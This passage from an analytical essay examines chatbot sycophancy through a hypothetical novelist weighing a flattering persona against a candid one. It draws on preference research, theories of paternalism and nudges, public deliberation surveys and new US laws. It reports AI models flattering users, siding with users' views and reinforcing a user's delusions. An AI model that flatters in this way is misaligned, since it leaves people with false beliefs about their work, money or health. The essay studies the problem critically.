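4. They checked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave higher ratings to answers with more of the matching feature.

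On average, they found no detectable link. Length was most strongly associated with ratings. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" were associated with lower ratings.

This doesn't show that people were insincere about their priorities, because some of the matching features were crude. For "factual and informative", the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, and a false answer can contain plenty of both. When they instead used other participants' perceptions of each model, people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it.

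So people's stated priorities seem to match the qualities they perceive in answers, but those perceptions can be wrong. Longer answers, for instance, also struck participants as more factual. Nora could be making a similar mistake. If she clicks thumbs-up on flattery because she takes it for an honest opinion, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often did, she wants honesty both when she clicks and when she writes her instructions. The company would then be wrong to conclude that she secretly prefers praise.

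More specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when Chen and colleagues used only feedback from earlier conversations. A company may therefore learn more about what Nora will value from an instruction such as "name the weakest scene first" than from "be honest", although the study tested this only for length.

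Personal information barely helped predict which answer someone would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve that figure, and the most useful personal information raised it by only 0.13 percentage points. The researchers had only about six conversations per person, so a company with months of someone's chats might do better. PRISM's survey also had no question that made people choose between praise and candour, so it did not test Nora's conflict.

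### Social media use that people would limit

Evidence from social media suggests that many people use a product more than they would choose to in advance. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 US adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other apps, starting the next day. In that group, 89% chose to set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they always used their phones as they had planned.

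For three weeks, the researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. Their use fell by 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems that habit makes worse.

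*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports that people seemed to pay little attention to habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self foresees how long a visit will last and stays away if the visit won't be worth the time. Real users have less foresight, so they probably get drawn into more visits that they would have declined if they had known how long they would stay.

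However, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of daily use for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the product. The researchers estimate that overuse costs US social media users about $20 billion a year, but that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. Similarly, Nora could regret a third hour of compliments and still gain a lot from the chatbot.

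This evidence is also indirect, because the participants limited how long they used an app, whereas Nora has to decide how the chatbot should speak to her. A closer test would be to offer users a lock that keeps the candid persona on for a month, then measure how many take it and how much they would pay for it. The way the company presented the lock would matter. Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and think that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

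### Ways to find a reflective preference

A company can't observe what Nora would want after informed and unhurried thought, but it could look for evidence in several ways.

One way to decide which of Nora's preferences should count is to ask her later which chats she regrets. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies compare how much people wanted to use a product with how much they did. In their model the difference is p/(1 − p), where p is the product's "moreishness", so if Nora wanted two chats and had six, p is 0.8. They also suggest checking whether people are more or less satisfied after longer sessions. But they warn against simply minimising regret, since someone who never opens the app has none. Users also can't regret missing something they never found out about. If Nora has seen only praise, she won't know that she missed a comment that would have fixed her third chapter.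 And if agents reject the novel for reasons unrelated to its quality, she may blame the praise even though the novel deserved it.

Another way is to let her choose in advance, for example by fixing the persona on Sunday for the week ahead. This separates the choice from the next compliment, but it doesn't guarantee a calm decision. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) cites an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Nora might likewise choose one persona for next week on the day a magazine accepts her story and another on the day it rejects it.

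The company could also help Nora make a better-informed choice by showing her both personas' replies to the same chapter and describing which problems the flattering reply leaves out. The 54.6% of people who chose the agreeing chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had no description of that kind. Seeing one might change Nora's choice or confirm that she wants the praise anyway. If the description were fair, the company would learn more from either result than from her clicks. If it told her only how flattery affects people on average, she would still have to guess how it affects her.

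Finally, a chatbot could help her think the choice through. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested guided reflection on different questions with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In the larger of their two studies, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple apple-picking simulation was behaving respectfully.

1. Each participant commented on some examples of the character's behaviour.
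2. A language model guessed which features the participant was relying on, and suggested others that they might have overlooked.
3. The participant explained why each feature did or did not matter to them.
4. The model used the whole conversation to predict how the participant would judge 50 other scenes.

In the second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas faced by a self-driving car. Across the two studies, the reflective conversations made the predictions 9% to 12% more accurate than a similar method without them.

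This is encouraging, but the samples were small. Participants also judged the 50 scenes after the conversation, which may have shaped the judgements that the model predicted. That would be a bigger problem for Nora, since a sycophantic chatbot guiding her reflection might find good reasons for whichever persona she already favoured. She would do better to talk it over with a friend or a different chatbot.

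### Ideals for show and the missing inner self

A sceptic might say that people claim to want candour because it sounds better than asking for compliments. Saying that truth matters is easy, and PRISM's participants rated both factual and helpful answers at nearly 90 out of 100 for importance. The sceptic could ask Nora to prove her preference by keeping the candid persona for a month while she can switch to the flattering one with a click.

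Passing that test would be good evidence that she means what she says, but a failure would be much harder to interpret. Many smokers sincerely want to quit and still smoke, so she could lapse because she has weak self-control, because her stated ideal was insincere or because she found that candour didn't help. The social media users who paid for time limits show that at least some people will give something up to live by their stated preferences.

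Infante and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what people would have chosen without those errors. This method assumes that every person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes are distorted by ordinary psychology. Infante and colleagues see no good reason to believe in such an agent.

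Inconsistency between two choices doesn't show which one was wrong. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. How the researchers put the question clearly affected the answers, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low. If Nora prefers praise from a chatbot at midnight and candour at breakfast, the inconsistency alone is no reason to give her breakfast preference more weight.

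They develop the argument with two imaginary customers in a cafeteria.

1. Joe takes whichever of the cream cake and the fruit is displayed more prominently.
2. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control.
3. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health. But no known rule of reasoning determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health.
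4. If reasoning leaves the question open, he makes no mistake by following his inclination and taking the more prominent item.
5. Correcting all of Joe's errors therefore need not reveal one true preference that stays the same however the cafeteria displays the food.

Some psychological theories separate slow, reflective thinking from fast, automatic thinking, but the reflective part of the mind may not be a rational agent. Infante and colleagues argue that reflective thinking evolved later and mainly helps when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason why reflective thinking should have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues say their two selves do not depend on any particular psychological theory, but their calculations do require a deliberate self with settled values.

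In Nora's case, the objection is strong on some questions and weak on others. Even if she were perfectly informed, and knew that praise would cheer her up this evening and how much criticism would improve the book, she might not be able to work out by reasoning how to weigh one against the other. In that case, a company could not discover her reflective preference between them, because she would not have one.

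Her beliefs about the chapter are different. Infante and colleagues accept that people can make clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. If flattery convinces Nora that the novel is ready and she sends it to agents when it isn't, she has made a mistake by the standard of her own aim, and we can see that without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

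In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) replies to Infante and colleagues, questioning their claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. A defender of reflective preferences can make a modest case without assuming an inner agent. Nora has aims, beliefs and regrets, and anyone can ask whether a choice fits them. This works well when she believes something false. It is much less useful for someone like Luca in TechRadar's interviews, who knew that the chatbot was only repeating his own view and enjoyed it anyway.

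Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could instead respect people's choices, even those that depend on context. This would not automatically favour the flattering persona, because Nora's custom instructions and any decision to lock the candid persona for a week are choices too, just as her clicks are. Someone still has to decide what happens when one of her choices would undo another.

### When flattery changes the person who judges it

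Asking a user later whether she regrets choosing a flattering persona assumes that flattery hasn't changed her standards, but either a flattering or a candid persona could teach her to prefer it. After six months of praise, she might hear any criticism as an attack and sincerely say she has no regrets. After six months with a candid persona, she might have learned to enjoy criticism and approve of that persona just as sincerely.

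Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study was too short to show whether this happens, but it is a realistic possibility. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. Nora's preference between the two personas is uncertain.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that an AI system should do more than satisfy people's current preferences, because it also helps form them. They model a person's preferences and beliefs as changing at each step of an interaction, depending partly on what the system does and how it presents its options. They propose limits on how a system may change someone. Nora's case shows how well those limits deal with flattery.

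Kanwal and Tran's "reflective endorsement" limit requires that the person, looking back, would not much prefer a different course. But she would be judging by the preferences she has at the end, so this is the regret test again, and a Nora who has learned to resent criticism would pass it. Their "inner coherence" limit restricts conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. They intend it to protect deeper commitments, but it measures only the amount of conflict. If Nora gave up trying to become a better writer and wanted only compliments, the conflict would disappear.

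"Bounded influence" addresses the problem more directly by limiting how far and how fast the system can shift a person's preferences from what they would have been under some baseline.

| | Flattering persona | Baseline: no chatbot | Baseline: ordinary default chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After 3 months | 6.5 | 8 | 6.8 |
| After 6 months | 5 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Sum of the six monthly gaps from the flattering persona | | 10.5 | 2.1 |

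If the limit on the total were 5, the flattering persona would exceed it when compared with no chatbot and stay well under it when compared with a default that also flatters. The result therefore depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that minimal intervention might suit some settings and a human tutor others. The formula also ignores whether a change is good or bad. A patient, candid persona that taught Nora to welcome criticism could count as much toward the limit as one that taught her to resent it.

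"Epistemic integrity" is a more reliable criterion when a chatbot has changed the user who is judging it. It requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences should not be expected to grow. Suppose Nora first thinks each of ten literary agents has a 20% chance of asking to see her whole manuscript. After a month of flattery she raises this to 70%, and then none of them asks. By one standard measure, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for a yes, 0 for a no), her average error has risen from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.7² = 0.49. This increase is the same whether or not she now likes the persona that encouraged her.

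This limit covers factual errors but not tastes or values, and it doesn't settle whether an evening's comfort is worth a slower revision. It is also a weak minimum requirement, because a chatbot that found Nora badly overconfident and left her that way would meet it. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may also help reduce such errors where good evidence exists.

Their last proposal is that a system unsure of what someone wants should keep that person's options open and avoid pushing them far in one direction. For Nora, that would mean making it easy to switch personas and occasionally showing her a candid reply while the flattering persona is on, so that she remembers what she is turning down.

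Kanwal and Tran offer no experiments, and they acknowledge that their limits reflect value judgements and that other limits could be reasonable. Their reply doesn't establish which version of Nora has the authority to choose, but it shows that she can leave that question open and still check whether a persona makes her beliefs less accurate.

A writer choosing between a candid and a flattering chatbot persona could test both before she commits to a setting. For each persona, she would write down how she expects agents or a writing group to respond to a chapter, then compare her forecasts with their actual responses. A friend who has not read the chatbot's praise could help her interpret the results. She might then use the candid persona for chapters she plans to send out and the flattering one on bad evenings. If her forecasts stay accurate and she still enjoys the praise, it would be hard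 to call her choice a mistake.

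## When limiting flattery is paternalistic

Suppose Nora tests both personas carefully and still keeps the flattering one. A company that then removed it for her own good would be paternalistic. People also call companies paternalistic for never building such a persona, or for building one and adding a warning, but that charge is much less obviously fair.

### Dworkin's definition

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that one party's act or omission towards another is paternalistic when three conditions hold.

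1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented.
3. The first party does it only in the belief that it will make the other person better off, or promote that person's interests or values.

A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets meets all three conditions for a rider who would rather not wear one. Interference is the hardest condition to define. Dworkin imagines a father who distrusts one child's judgement about money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. Nora might likewise have no claim to a flattering persona that a company has never sold her.

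Some philosophers define paternalism more broadly. *Internal and External Paternalism* includes interfering with a person's decision-making and ignoring their values, as well as acting against their will. On that definition, more of what a chatbot company does could be paternalistic.

Calling an act paternalistic also doesn't settle whether it is wrong, because some people think paternalism is sometimes justified. Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary. In their standard example, which comes from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he did. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes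 the soft view as the claim that restricting a person's choice can be justified only if the choice was not substantially voluntary.

A soft paternalist might show Nora what the flattering persona leaves out before switching it on, while a hard paternalist might refuse to switch it on.

Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If Nora wants daily praise because she thinks it will get her published, she may be wrong about the means, and what Dworkin calls a weak paternalist could have grounds to interfere. If she wants the praise because she enjoys it, only a strong paternalist, who thinks people's ends can also be mistaken, would have such grounds.

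### Mill on liberty and harm to others

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to other people. Dworkin starts from this principle in his essay *Paternalism* and finds two arguments behind it.

One utilitarian argument against paternalism is that adults usually know their own interests and circumstances better than officials do, so interference tends to do more harm than good. Dworkin replies that this supports only a presumption against interference, which evidence could overturn in a particular kind of case. Flattery might be such a case, since people in several experiments misjudged it, mistaking agreement for fairness. But those experiments don't show that a company or a government would judge it better on users' behalf.

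Mill's other argument is that choosing has value in itself. He wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. But he made an exception for people who would sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good.

Most users can switch off a flattering persona in seconds, so for them it is nothing like slavery. The comparison is more useful for someone in a delusional spiral. If a chatbot has helped convince a man that he is trapped in a false universe, his wish to keep talking to it is weak evidence that he is choosing freely. A soft paternalist could interrupt him and still hold that adults should generally decide for themselves.

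Preventing harm to others is a separate reason to limit flattery, and acting on it isn't paternalistic. Mill thought that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A chatbot that tells a furious user to confront a neighbour tonight is closer to the second case.

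The harm principle supports rules against encouraging dangerous acts, such as visiting a chemotherapy patient when you have a cold. Most flattery is less harmful to others. Users whose chatbots took their side in a quarrel were less likely to apologise, which is a loss to the other person, but few people would want a law against friends who take their side. The harm principle gives no reason to stop Nora from hearing that her dialogue is wonderful.

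### Six decisions about a flattering persona

The table applies Dworkin's conditions to six things that a company or a government might do.

| Decision | Interferes with users? | Without their consent? | For their own good? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer never offers a flattering preset | Probably not | Yes | Depends on its reasons | Probably not |
| It offers one with a plain label | No | No, users pick it | Not the usual reason | No |
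| It makes the default flattering without saying so | Yes, by misleading them | Yes | Only if it means to comfort them | Usually not, but deceptive |
| It withdraws a persona people rely on | Arguably | Yes | Depends on its reasons | Sometimes |
| It shows a warning or sets a candid default | No | Often | Usually | Not on Dworkin's definition |
| A government bans the preset | Yes | Yes, for those who want it | Usually | Yes, unless the aim is to protect others |

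The label in the second row has to describe the flattery, as "Agrees with you and praises your work more than it deserves" does. A label like "Friendly" describes only the tone. Few companies would want to put the more accurate label on a menu, and their reluctance is a reason to ask whether users who pick a vaguer one have really chosen flattery.

Secretly making a chatbot flatter users by default could itself be paternalistic. Doctors who hide bad news to protect a patient's mood are telling what Dworkin calls a paternalistic lie. A company that hid candid assessments because users found them upsetting would be doing much the same, and ChatGPT's hidden profiles come close to this if Mikhail Parakhin's account of them is right. A company that flatters users only to bring them back isn't acting paternalistically, but it has even less justification.

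Whether withdrawing a persona is paternalistic depends partly on the company's motive. OpenAI gave low use as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, and dropping a product because few people use it isn't paternalistic. Concern for attached users may also have played a part. Under Dworkin's third condition, an act is paternalistic only if concern for the person's good is the sole motive, though he asks whether this is too strict when motives are mixed. One looser test is whether the company would have kept the persona if it had believed the persona was harmless. If so, concern for users made the difference, and those who lost the persona could reasonably call the decision paternalistic.

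Withdrawing a persona also differs from never offering it, because the company has invited people to build habits around it. Whatever the company's motive, users can fairly expect notice and time to adjust. The fact that the company pays for the servers does little to justify giving them only a week's notice.

A government ban on flattering presets would be what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, in which the state restricts one group to protect another. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, who know the risk and accept it. Banning the presets would also be hard paternalism, since it would stop informed users as well as uninformed ones from choosing them. A government that wanted only soft paternalism could require a plain label and a confirmation screen.

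### Whether declining to flatter interferes with anyone

A company that refuses to build a flattering persona has a simple defence.

1. To interfere with people's liberty, you have to stop them from doing something they were free to do, or withhold something they have a claim to.
2. Nobody has a claim to someone else's praise.
3. A user who wants praise can still get it from a friend or another chatbot.
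4. A company that declines to flatter therefore interferes with no one.

This defence works well for a single company in a varied market, just as a bakery that sells no doughnuts hasn't restricted its customers. It is also stronger if the company's reason concerns its own conduct. A company could follow an honesty rule such as "We don't tell people things we think are false" without any view on what is good for Nora.

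The usual reply is that a few companies set the terms of chatbot use for hundreds of millions of people. If all of them dropped flattering personas, the third premise would be much weaker. Nora could leave, but she would lose the chatbot's memory of her novel, and the alternatives might be worse at everything else. Dropping these personas would be a matter of taste for one small developer, but it starts to look more like a public rule when three or four large ones decide on it together.

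The reply establishes that these companies have a great deal of power and should explain how they use it, but not that each of them must supply whatever users want. At present, it is also a stronger argument for offering candour than for offering flattery. All 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. Users can find praise almost anywhere, but may have to write careful instructions to get balanced advice. If concentrated power gives companies a duty to widen choice, they should prioritise a properly candid persona.

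The defence is weakest when a company goes beyond not offering flattery and blocks users' own attempts to get it. Suppose Nora writes in her custom instructions, "Tell me every chapter is brilliant." A model that ignores this overrides her request about her own conversation. It could instead treat the request as role-play and still answer candidly when she seriously asks whether to send the chapter out. She could then enjoy the praise she asked for without the company having to vouch for it.

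### Agreeing to be flattered

Someone who picks an honestly labelled flattering persona has consented to flattery in general. A particular compliment could still deceive them, because they don't know which compliments they have earned.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100 draft chapters are ready to send to an agent. The candid persona calls 18 of those 20 ready, but also mistakenly calls 8 of the other 80 ready. The flattering persona calls all 20 ready, along with 64 of the other 80.

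| | Chapters it calls ready | Of those, actually ready | Chance that "ready" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid persona | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| Flattering persona | 84 | 20 | 24% |

If Nora keeps these figures in mind, the flattering persona doesn't deceive her. When she hears "ready", she puts the chance at 24%, barely above the 20% she started with. But if she briefly forgets the label, perhaps because this compliment is unusually specific, she may take it as a candid verdict and put the chance at 69%. She would then believe something false, even though she had genuinely consented to the flattery.

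The more firmly she remembers the label, the less she can learn from a compliment, and possibly the less it can cheer her up. But some people, including two of TechRadar's interviewees, enjoy praise they don't believe. Like the audience at a magic show, they have agreed to enjoy something they know isn't real, and they don't base decisions on it.

A closer parallel is a drug trial, in which patients agree that they may receive a placebo and don't know whether they have. Their consent is usually good enough because they know the trial's purpose, the trial ends, and a doctor monitors their health. A flattering preset can stay on for years with nobody monitoring the user, who may act on what it says about a lease or an illness.

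Consent to exaggerated praise is easier to accept than consent to missing facts, because a user who asks for compliments knows roughly what they will get. Someone who agrees to hear less bad news can't know which facts will be left out, such as how few people walk past the café they plan to open. A company could respect the choice of praise and still require every persona to mention facts relevant to money, health or safety.

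### Nudges and candid defaults

Warnings and defaults can influence people without taking options away. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call such measures nudges. A nudge makes one option more likely to be chosen by changing how the choice is presented, without adding significant cost. The cafeteria that Infante and colleagues used in their argument against preference purification is one of Thaler and Sunstein's best-known examples. Another is automatically enrolling employees in a pension plan they can easily leave, which raises savings.

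Thaler and Sunstein call their view libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because every option remains available, and paternalistic because it aims to help people reach their own goals. Dworkin objects to the word "paternalism". A health warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty, so it fails his first condition for paternalism, and he suggests that "benevolence" would do just as well.

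Their strongest argument is that someone has to arrange the options. Food in a cafeteria must go somewhere, and a chatbot must have some manner before the user opens the settings. Many users probably never open them, so whoever picks the default decides for them. A company can't avoid this choice by saying it leaves the matter to users. A candid default with an easy switch to praise seems better than the reverse, because users will notice missing praise but may not notice missing facts.

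Critics raise several objections to nudges, and they apply unevenly here.

- **Secrecy.** Office workers paid for more of their coffee when someone hung a picture of a pair of eyes above the pot, and most had not noticed the picture or connected it with paying. A company could avoid this by announcing its candid default and giving the reason. In a study of choices about end-of-life care, the default kept its effect when the researchers told people about it.
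- **Use of bad reasoning.** A default works partly because people tend to leave things as they are, which is no reason to prefer one persona. A plain warning does better on this count, since it gives users a reason and leaves them to weigh it.
- **Manipulation.** Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and people seem to judge it partly by whether they like the goal. In one series of experiments, people on the left of US politics accepted nudges illustrated with liberal aims and rejected them with conservative ones, and people on the right did the reverse.

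The wording of a label is a nudge as well. More patients choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. "Supportive" and "uncritical" could describe the same persona but attract very different numbers of users. The company that writes the label also benefits when users return, so it is not a neutral adviser on which persona suits them.

### Sugden's case for opportunity

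The economist Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, objects to the role that nudging gives to experts. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should stop advising an imagined planner who wants to improve people's choices. They should instead address people directly, because people have reason to want more opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want. His argument doesn't require people's preferences to be consistent. Someone who wants praise at night and criticism in the morning can regard both choices as her own, and she benefits from being able to make both.

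This suggests that chatbots should offer more personas. Nora should be able to choose among a flattering persona, a candid one, and perhaps several in between, without anyone needing to work out which she really wants.

Offering more personas doesn't always give users more useful options. If a persona called "Friendly" agrees with everything and its description doesn't mention this, it adds little for a user who wanted kindness without agreement, and that user may never find out that it does this.

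Sugden's approach also gives less help than Thaler and Sunstein's with choosing a default, since the same options exist whichever one comes first. But both approaches could support almost the same menu, with labels and easy switching. Thaler and Sunstein could support it because it helps people reach their goals, and Sugden because people can't use an opportunity they don't know they have.

### What the public thinks about informed choice

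No large survey appears to have asked whether adults should be free to choose a flattering chatbot. The nearest evidence is about humanlike chatbots. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion. Participants gave their opinions before and after reading balanced briefings, talking in small groups and questioning experts. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers, and the table shows those of the 393 Americans.

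| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after | Opposed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 23.4% | 18.7% | 71.0% |
| Make them as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 47.1% | 51.7% | 30.6% |
| Let them use the user's emotional cues to give support, only if the user is informed | 54.8% | 61.3% | 24.7% |
| Let them draw out the user's deepest thoughts and feelings to give support, only if the user is informed | 56.9% | 56.4% | 27.2% |
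| Let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 37.1% | 36.6% | 42.6% |
| Train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance | 67.6% | 72.8% | 13.2% |

Support for humanlike chatbots was 33 percentage points higher when users were informed. Discussion strengthened opposition to uninformed use but hardly changed the average American view of informed use. In the other three countries, majorities after discussion also opposed humanlike design for uninformed users and supported it for informed users.

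Yet Americans didn't think information was enough for every use. More opposed than supported a free choice that included romance, and nearly three-quarters wanted chatbots to stop at friendship. The public seems to accept emotional support from a chatbot that is open about what it is, but still wants some limits on the relationship. Before the discussions, Americans under 45 were roughly 20 to 40 points more favourable than older ones to several proposals for freer use, including romance.

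These answers are only indirect evidence about flattery. Users counted as "informed" if the chatbot had somehow reminded them that it was an AI designed in a particular way, which is much less informative than telling them that it praises bad work. The discussions also took place nearly two years before ChatGPT had a personality menu. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants in a later forum favoured humanlike AI agents that respond to emotional cues, and consistently supported transparency and user control.

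*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used the same proposals to study how chatbots influence opinion. 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading models. Three quarters discussed one of 12 topics, half of which were about chatbots, and the rest discussed travel as a control. Across the chatbot proposals, conversations about the topic tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the human discussions had (p = 0.01).

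The spread of opinions narrowed when people deliberated with each other and widened slightly when they talked to a chatbot, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain this, since a chatbot may push back less than a person with opposing views, but they did not test this. This possibility is a reason for caution about letting chatbots help the public decide how much chatbots should flatter.

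### Laws on sycophantic chatbots

US states have begun to regulate sycophancy directly, mostly to protect children. Mill excluded children from his harm principle and put the burden of proof on those who object to protecting them.

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, works largely by requiring companies to inform users. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Most of these requirements are no more than soft paternalism, because they inform people and let them keep chatting.

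California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Newsom had vetoed a 2025 bill that would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangerous behaviour.

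The version of SB 1119 that the Assembly committee considered in July also required measures to stop chatbots from giving children "excessively sycophantic" responses. It defined a response as sycophantic if it validates a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and as excessively so if it is likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or decision-making. This definition of sycophancy doesn't depend on whether the evidence supports the chatbot's agreement, so it could cover deserved agreement that mainly keeps a child talking and miss undeserved agreement that doesn't.

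New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the law bars companion chatbots from using flattery, claiming to be a real person or encouraging secrecy with anyone under 18. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists "flattery or sycophancy" among the banned features, with no requirement that it be excessive. The state's attorney general can sue, and penalties could include shutting a chatbot down.

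Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. For example, "well done" is deserved praise when a 12-year-old has solved a hard equation, but flattery when the answer is wrong. A cautious company might remove both, and the child would lose honest encouragement.

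Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, have made demands that also cover adults. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's autonomy (Attorneys General, 2025). They asked for 16 changes, including warnings that stay on the screen where users type, recalls of products if a company can't stop their dangerous sycophancy, and the separation of revenue decisions from safety decisions.

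The letter created no new rules, but it warned that companies might already be breaking laws on deceptive practices, defective products and the duty to warn. Eight states took a similar approach in October 2026, when they sued OpenAI for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults. A state that sues over deception mostly avoids the charge of paternalism, because it is defending people's ability to choose for themselves. The state would find it much harder to claim deception if a flattering persona were honestly labeled.

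California's and New York's limits on flattery apply only to minors, so an adult in either state can still choose a persona that overpraises. But rules for children can affect adults too. A company has to work out which users are under 18, and SB 1119 includes provisions on checking age. If a company can't tell whether a user is an adult, or if an adult refuses to prove their age, the safest course may be to give that user the children's version.
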